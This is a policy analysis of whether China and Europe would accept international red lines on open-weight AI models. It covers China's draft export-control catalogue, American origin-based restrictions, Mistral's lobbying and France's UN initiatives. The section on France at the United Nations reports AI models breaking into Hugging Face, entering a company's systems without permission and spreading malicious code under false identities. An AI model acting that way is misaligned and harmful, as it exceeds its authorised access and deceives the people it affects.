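At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some listeners concluded that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the danger. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes other parts of the speech, in which Xi said that AI was advancing at a staggering speed and asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems.

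Webster reads the speech as a sign that the government has not decided how to balance openness and control. Openness was the first of Xi's four principles and security the second, and he ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source comes from a 2017 government plan that predates today's language models, so it isn't a specific promise about weights. The warning about loss of control is also vague. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment points out that "control" here can mean the state's control over a technology and the people who use it, as well as keeping an AI system from going rogue.

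At the same conference, 29 countries signed up as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Its stated purpose is to close the "intelligence gap" between rich and developing countries. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier to lend money for development. WAICO mainly offers access to models that its members could already download before they joined.

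This gives developing countries a stake in any negotiation over red lines. A rule that stopped Chinese companies from publishing model weights would take a free product away from governments that cannot build a substitute, and many of those governments would need to sign a treaty for it to be truly international.

### How Beijing turned toward control

Officials were discussing restrictions before Xi spoke. In early July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The options went as far as forbidding public release, according to CNAS. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Later that month, the *Financial Times* reported that the consultations also covered training data and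 chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

Academics had already proposed restrictions. At the court's May meeting, for example, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers of rules. Developers would only have to file paperwork for ordinary open-source technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology that affects national security would normally stay closed.

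Another scholar, Huang Li, suggested a negative list that would bar a developer from publishing a model if people could use its weights to work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find weaknesses in computer systems. This is a capability prohibition on open release, and Huang developed it in research supported by a major Chinese state fund. Most Western proposals for red lines are less explicit about weights.

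Neither proposal had become law by August, when Cheung and Wang described the tiered system as an idea that legal scholars and Party media were discussing. In October the government published something more concrete.

### The draft catalogue of October 2026

China keeps a catalogue of export-controlled technologies. Companies may not export anything on its prohibited list, need a licence for anything on its restricted list, and can export other technologies freely after registering the contract, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. On 16 October 2026, the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026).

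For AI, the prohibited list would include models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in its data law, and high-performing agents made for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work (Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026)). It would also include AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code. The restricted list would include models trained on "important data", the next category down, and AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities.

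Some entries depend on a model's size or ability. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, gives three of the thresholds in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026): more than 10^26 FLOP of computation, more than 2 trillion parameters, and ability that ranks in the world's top ten. The account doesn't explain whether a model has to meet one of them or all three. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would exceed the size threshold. But Moonshot trained its predecessor, K2.5, with less than 7% of 10^26 FLOP, so if a model has to meet all three, the draft may cover few Chinese models or none.

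The computing figure matches the threshold in the Californian and New York laws, which would make it easier for negotiators to start from a common unit. Nothing suggests that the Chinese drafters chose it for that reason.

A top-ten test measures how valuable a technology is to China's competitors, not how dangerous it is. If other companies released ten better models, a model that could help make a weapon would drop out of the ranking but be just as dangerous. The catalogue also covers advanced solar cells, which suggests a concern with competition rather than danger. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, said regular revisions help stop others from "cherry-picking" cutting-edge technology.

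### Published weights and API access

The ministry's answers to reporters, in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), explain how the draft would treat a model on the restricted list.

| How someone abroad gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website, app or online software | No export licence needed |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | No export licence needed |
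| From weights the developer has already published | Outside the controls |
| From weights the developer publishes in future | Automatic licence |
| From a cloud that the Chinese company owns abroad | Automatic licence may apply |
| Installed on other servers abroad | Licence needed |

A Chinese company could sell foreigners access to its strongest model without a licence, but would need one to publish the same model's weights. The objection predicts this difference. The requirement burdens developers little for now, because the ministry promises that an open-source release could go ahead more or less as soon as the developer reported it. But officials could later refuse licences that they now grant automatically, and they have no similar power over API access. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing isn't shutting off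 its models but is making clear that it can.

Supporters of red lines would favour a closed service because its developer can filter and monitor it. The Chinese ministry's distinction is instead based on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and the API exclusion doesn't depend on how well the provider's filters work. A foreign customer could therefore get help with hacking from a poorly guarded Chinese service without the export rule applying.

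The treatment of private installations is even odder, because a company would need a licence to install a restricted model for one bank in Jakarta but could publish the weights to every bank in the world under an automatic licence. America's short-lived Diffusion Framework had the same quirk. In both cases officials wanted to supervise transfers without damaging open source, and ended up controlling the smaller transfer more strictly.

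The automatic licence presumably doesn't help with the prohibited list, because nobody can get a licence for a prohibited export. A developer could not publish a model trained on core data. The outcome is less clear for an ordinary coding model that can also write malicious code. Officials could block its release abroad outright if they counted it as malicious-code technology, but if they reserved that entry for specialised tools, the models that matter most to open developers would not be covered.

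The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have adopted a final version since. Officials published an earlier draft revision in December 2022 and adopted it a year later, with immediate effect, according to Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023). They consulted on another in January 2025 and adopted it that July. A similar pace would put the final text between spring and autumn 2027.

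Until then, exporters have to register transfers of the listed technologies. They must state on the form who will receive the technology and in which country, which is hard to do for a file that anyone can download. Still, Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another AI company, had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews, notes that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so registration did not give the company new permission to operate internationally. The releases do show that the interim system can process an open release within days, at least for two well-known companies whose success the government wanted to publicise.

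### American rules about where a model comes from

American measures against Chinese models are mostly based on country of origin. In December 2025 the annual defence law ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. By July 2026, politicians in Washington were discussing bans on models from particular countries and labels showing where a model came from. Sharma observes that every restriction Congress had passed applied to government purchasing. She doubts that a general ban on downloads would be lawful.

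Seven senators have also urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models, citing the programme to remove Huawei's equipment from American networks. Congress set aside $1.9 billion for the programme, which takes Chinese equipment out of rural telephone networks, but the approved costs grew to $4.98 billion, and six years later the work is still unfinished. Replacing a model is usually easier than replacing a radio mast, and Sharma thinks most users could still switch without much trouble. Switching will become harder as they build more software around one family of models.

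None of these measures sets a red line on capabilities. A ban by country of origin would stop a power company from using a harmless Chinese translation model but let it use an American model that was excellent at hacking. Moonshot could still publish any model it liked, and criminals could still download it. The measures address a legitimate concern, dependence on a rival country, but they don't make dangerous systems any rarer. They also give Beijing a reason to suspect that an American proposal for safety limits is really about market share. Yuyuan Tantian already contrasts Washington's sorting of countries into friends and rivals with what it calls China's objective, measurable criteria.

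### Would Beijing agree to a limit?

The pessimistic case is strong but incomplete. China gains from open release, and two Chinese scholars describe its open models as a source of technological spillover that is hard for American regulators to block. Even if Beijing signed an agreement, prohibited models could still get out because, as CNAS warns, a model that passed a badly designed test would spread widely before anyone found the mistake.

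Yet China could have several of these benefits without publishing anything dangerous. The Chinese army can get a copy of a model directly from the company that made it, and so can Huawei if it wants to adapt its chips. Ministries in Africa or Southeast Asia need models they can run themselves, but mostly for translation, administration and customer service. China would lose very little of this by agreeing to keep knowledge of biological weapons out of published models.

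Hacking is different because nobody can yet separate it from programming, which is what Chinese models are doing best at. Kimi K3 became known for topping a leaderboard for building web pages. A strict limit on the hacking ability of published models would therefore threaten the product Chinese companies most want to give away, even though the Chinese government seems more worried about AI in hacking than in biology.

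The form of the limit would matter as much as its subject. Chinese negotiators would almost certainly notice that a limit on open releases would fall mainly on Moonshot and DeepSeek, while a ceiling on building models would stop the American companies first, so Beijing would have less reason to refuse the ceiling. But China also needs a treaty less than it might seem. Chinese experts told Webster that a country a few months behind will see the Americans run into trouble first. Chinese officials could then block the next open release without a treaty.

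The more hopeful reading rests on what Beijing has already done. The Commerce Ministry justified the new AI controls partly by citing the harm non-state groups could do with AI-generated malicious code, and said it wanted AI to stay under human control. The draft's biomedical section would forbid exporting techniques for genetically modifying dangerous microbes or enhancing their traits, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). In September, Beijing and Washington set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026).

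This evidence shows that Beijing wants to keep certain tools from leaving the country, not that it is willing to do without them. The microbe entry covers laboratory techniques, not AI models. The ban on exporting malicious-code technology would not stop a Chinese company from developing it, and Reuters reports that Anthropic's Mythos has prompted Chinese companies to pursue their own versions. Beijing might be much more willing to accept a common rule against publishing such systems than one against having them.

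Such an agreement is probably the easiest one for the two governments to reach, since each could keep its strongest models and promise not to let them spread. It would reduce the danger from criminals and terrorists but, as defenders of open models fear, it would also leave the most capable AI to a few companies and the two states that supervise them. A serious accident could quickly make the agreement more attractive. Webster suggests that a laboratory demonstration of an AI-designed pathogen might change minds in Beijing, and that if a Chinese model caused a disaster, officials would dread the kind of blame China received over Covid. Even then, he thinks they might settle for cleaner training data and stronger refusals instead of ending open release.

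## Does Europe's pursuit of open and sovereign AI stand in the way?

Most of the AI that Europeans use comes from outside Europe. When an American order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June 2026, European customers lost a service that no European government could restore. Nobody can switch off a downloaded model that way, so officials in Paris and Brussels often treat openness and sovereignty as a single policy. But sovereignty mostly doesn't require publishing powerful models. If it did, Europe would have a strong reason to resist limits on them.

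### What officials mean by sovereignty

European officials generally call an AI service sovereign if no foreign company or government can cut it off or inspect the data that passes through it. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the Brussels think tank that published *Beyond the Binary*, told the European Commission in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that open technology serves this goal because users can host it themselves, have it independently audited and modify it without relying on a foreign supplier.

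A customer can do all this with a private copy of the weights. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral that lets its services run the company's models on infrastructure France controls. The US government could not interrupt that arrangement even if Mistral never published the models. Publication adds protection against Mistral itself, which might raise its prices, go bankrupt or accept a foreign buyer. It also helps small companies that would struggle to negotiate a private copy. A limit on publishing dangerous models would therefore hurt a start-up in Lyon more than it would hurt the French state.

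Open weights also do not guarantee independence. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and CFG warns that adopting them uncritically would replace one dependency with another. A ministry also needs computers to run the models it downloads, and CFG estimates that the EU has 5% to 6% of the world's AI computing power, compared with roughly 75% for the United States.

### What the money pays for

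Very little of Europe's support for AI depends on whether the resulting models are open.

| Programme | Size | Does it require open models? |
|---|---|---|
| InvestAI (EU, February 2025) | €200 billion that the EU hopes to mobilise, including €20 billion for very large computing centres | No |
| Investment pledges at the Paris summit (February 2025) | €109 billion, mostly private | No |
| AI Factories (EU) | 19 publicly funded computing hubs | No |
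| Apply AI strategy (EU, October 2025) | About €1 billion | No, but it encourages public bodies to buy European, with a focus on open source |
| OpenEuroLLM (EU, February 2025) | €37.4 million | Yes |
| Public procurement across the EU | About €2 trillion a year, on everything from roads to software | No |

OpenEuroLLM, a consortium building open models for Europe's languages, has a budget of less than one five-thousandth of what InvestAI is meant to raise. CFG has suggested giving open projects priority access to the AI Factories' computers, which would cost nothing extra.

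A ban on publishing models above a capability line would leave nearly all this spending intact. A cap on training compute would be a much bigger problem. The Commission wants its Frontier AI Initiative to produce a European frontier model, and the very large computing centres make little sense if nobody may use them for large training runs. Under the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, Europe would have to stop well short of models that American and Chinese companies already have. A ceiling on capability would suit Europe better because it would let later developers catch up.

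### What Mistral wants

Mistral publishes some models and sells others. In 2025 customers could get Mistral Medium 3 only as a service or a private installation, but that December the company published the weights of the larger Mistral Large 3. On 6 October, Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026) presented Mistral Large 4, the successor to Large 3, as a bet on EU sovereignty. Mistral released the model's weights on 29 October, as Dotson (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4*.

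Mistral has close ties to the French state but is not state-owned. Macron has made it the standard-bearer of French innovation, according to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026). Bpifrance, the state investment bank, owns a stake, as do Nvidia and several American venture funds. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became the largest shareholder in September 2025. A year later, Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, the largest funding round in European tech history, according to Baba Aissa's *Mistral lève 3 milliards d'euros pour imposer l'IA souveraine* (2026).

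Mistral AI set out its requests to governments in a policy paper called *European AI*. Most of its 22 measures would bring European companies customers, computing power or staff. For example:

- Public bodies in strategic sectors would prefer suppliers under European control, unless no suitable one exists, the need is urgent or existing systems require another.
- EU institutions would spend at least €20 million a year on European AI tools and train their staff to use them.
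- Businesses would get a tax credit of 20% for using certified European AI infrastructure, or 30% if they were small or in a strategic sector.
- Developers training models in the EU above a set amount of computation would have to do so on certified European infrastructure, particularly for public-sector and critical uses.

The last proposal would use safety law's compute threshold for industrial policy. On safety law itself, Mistral mostly asks for clarity. It wants the EU to define the AI Act's thresholds for systemic risk and to have standards and guidelines ready before new rules apply, which could delay those rules. It doesn't ask the EU to exempt powerful open models from safety duties, and it doesn't mention red lines.

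Mistral's public statements are much more combative. In September 2026, as leaders of American labs called for a slowdown, the company told AFP that some firms were promoting regulations designed to favour them over their competitors. It also acknowledged that models become powerful actors once they have tools and some freedom to act, and that careless deployment of AI agents had already had serious consequences (Estado de Minas, *Empresa de IA Mistral critica atores*, 2026). Two weeks later Mensch told CNBC that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". Mistral had no plans to slow down (Constantin, *'A cover for the negligence'*, 2026).

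Mistral proposes putting suitable infrastructure, supervision and strict access rights around each agent. This is Mensch's 2023 argument applied to models that act on their own. It is good advice for a bank, but it still does nothing about people who download the weights to misuse them. Negligence at closed labs also doesn't make open release safer.

The accusation is also awkward for Mistral. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that the company had published a framework for moderating what users type but nothing on testing its models for dangerous abilities, while several rivals had published much fuller safety plans. Mistral has since signed the EU's Code of Practice, which includes a chapter on safety.

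Mensch also has a commercial reason to promote openness. In July he warned businesses that closed providers keep their customers' data and compete with them, and Stan (2026) observed in *Mistral CEO* that this was a pitch for Mistral itself.

### France at the United Nations

The French government's position is less clear. In Seoul in May 2024, France and 26 other countries agreed to work on thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, which France was to host. The closing statement of that summit, held in Paris in February 2025, called for AI to be open, inclusive and safe but contained no thresholds. About 60 countries signed it, including China. The United States and Britain refused, and the British government complained that the text did too little on global governance and national security.

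On 21 September 2026, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Ireland, Denmark and the president of the European Commission signed the joint statement on keeping frontier AI under human control, but France did not. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautions that not signing is different from opposing the principle, and the minister responsible for AI had not explained France's absence. Still, the split contrasts with 2023, when Germany joined France in resisting duties on foundation models.

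Macron offered a different plan the next day, in his last speech to the General Assembly as president. He invited countries that did not want to become "vassals" of either great power to pool their computing power and money to build an open-source frontier model, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Duma. His intended partners were other European states, Canada, India, Brazil, Singapore, and countries in Africa and the Gulf, according to the Azerbaijani news site Haqqin. At the same session, Donald Trump rejected any attempt to control AI and said existing courts could deal with the problems it caused, the Korean outlet inews24 reported.

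The day after Macron's speech, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a meeting on AI. Foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot summoned Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to explain what had gone wrong that summer, and also invited Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), Barrot writes that the meeting was held because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and because several versions of Anthropic's Claude had entered a company's systems without permission and tried to distribute malicious code under false identities. He calls models that act outside their makers' limits a real threat, and describes the meeting as the start of a slow but "irreversible" effort at international regulation.

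Both of Barrot's examples involve closed labs. A government that thinks the danger lies mainly in what happens inside American companies can call for international supervision while supporting open models, without seeing a contradiction. On 25 September Macron, standing beside Pope Leo XIV, called for an international organisation for AI, according to Noovo Info's *IA* (2026).

Macron's two proposals are compatible unless the shared model becomes dangerous. An international body with real powers might then have to forbid France, India and Brazil to publish a model they had paid for together. Macron's term ends in May 2027, so he will probably not be in office if that happens.

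France has gone furthest towards a ban to protect children. In November, on the eve of a charter's adoption at the Paris Peace Forum, Macron called for a ban on AI that poses a risk to them, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). As with the EU's new ban on abuse images, whether the objection applies depends on whether the rule covers only services that harm children or also models that someone could adapt to do so.

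The steadiest French support for red lines comes from outside the government. CeSIA, the Paris centre that helps run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, has kept pressing for international thresholds, though it acknowledges in its research agenda that some red lines could be mistakes.

### Buying open, with conditions

CFG thinks Europe can have both openness and safety if it funds them together. One track of its dual-track strategy would prepare society for misuse of AI that Europe doesn't control, with incident monitoring, shared threat intelligence, and help for small businesses and operators of critical infrastructure. The other would direct public purchasing towards European open-weight developers so that they could survive without direct subsidies. CFG notes that European funding goes largely to computing and model training, with comparatively little for preparedness.

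CFG argues for spending on both because open models sit "on a knife's edge". A single serious misuse could discredit openness altogether and lead governments to restrict it severely. CFG compares this with nuclear power, where accidents changed public attitudes and regulation for decades.

The comparison is useful, but governments don't all react to an accident alike. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power and closed its last reactors in 2023, while France still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear plants. An attack with an open model could divide European governments in the same way. Accidents also don't always drive customers away. The share of American businesses paying OpenAI rose slightly in July 2026, the month its models broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI still controlled its models, so a frightened government would be more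 likely to impose a ban after an attack with an open model than after one with a closed model.

The risk gives supporters of open models a reason of their own to accept limits. Scott Alexander expects a damaging attack, followed by a government clampdown. CFG wants safeguards in place early enough to prevent the attack, or at least to keep the clampdown from eliminating harmless models too.

CFG's plan differs most clearly from Mistral's on public purchasing. Mistral would judge suppliers mainly by who controls them, where they store data, how open their models are and how much energy they use. CFG would also prefer suppliers that had published safety evaluations over equally capable ones that had not. That would reward an open developer for running a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, without prohibiting any releases.

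CFG partly acknowledges the drawbacks of its plan. It found that Mistral's models trailed the leading American and Chinese systems by 6 to 12 months and cost more per token, so a preference for European models would make taxpayers pay more for weaker products. CFG would therefore let public bodies buy closed models that were materially better, and would spread contracts among several European developers. Both measures would leave less money for the ecosystem the plan is supposed to build.

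### Will European models reach the line?

Europe's strategy may hardly matter if its models are too weak to cross any likely red line, but how far they lag is disputed. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* described Mistral as clearly outdistanced, even more so since Anthropic released Mythos. Mensch, however, told CNBC that the American lead was "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next generation would close the gap "very significantly".

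Even on the pessimistic estimate, European models could soon be capable enough for a prohibition to affect them. By July 2026 four closed models had completed the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A developer 6 to 12 months behind them would do the same by the middle of 2027. António Guterres has asked states to agree on a framework by late 2027, so European models could easily reach that capability before any treaty came into force. The calculation is rough, because CFG's estimate concerns general benchmarks and predates Mistral Large 4.

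Hacking is also the ability Europe would find hardest to give up. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) presented the release as giving companies more control over their cybersecurity. CFG wants European institutions to run open models for defence so that they don't have to send sensitive data through foreign providers. Hugging Face, a Franco-American company, needed such a model in July and had to use a Chinese one. A limit on biological knowledge would be as small a sacrifice for Europe as for China.

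Europe is more likely to bargain over the terms of a limit than to block one. France has a veto in the Security Council but used its presidency to put AI on the agenda, while the United States gave the clearest refusal at the UN. French negotiators may well ask for an exemption for open models or for models that several governments own together. But they have already accepted the AI Act, whose exemption for open-source models excludes those classed as posing systemic risk.

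An exemption for governments that share weights among themselves would be easier to defend than one for public downloads. Macron's coalition could then keep a powerful model on its members' own servers without releasing it publicly. The members would need to guard it, since a leak from any one of them would have the same effect as publication. Small firms and countries outside the coalition would have to ask it for access, much as they now ask American companies.
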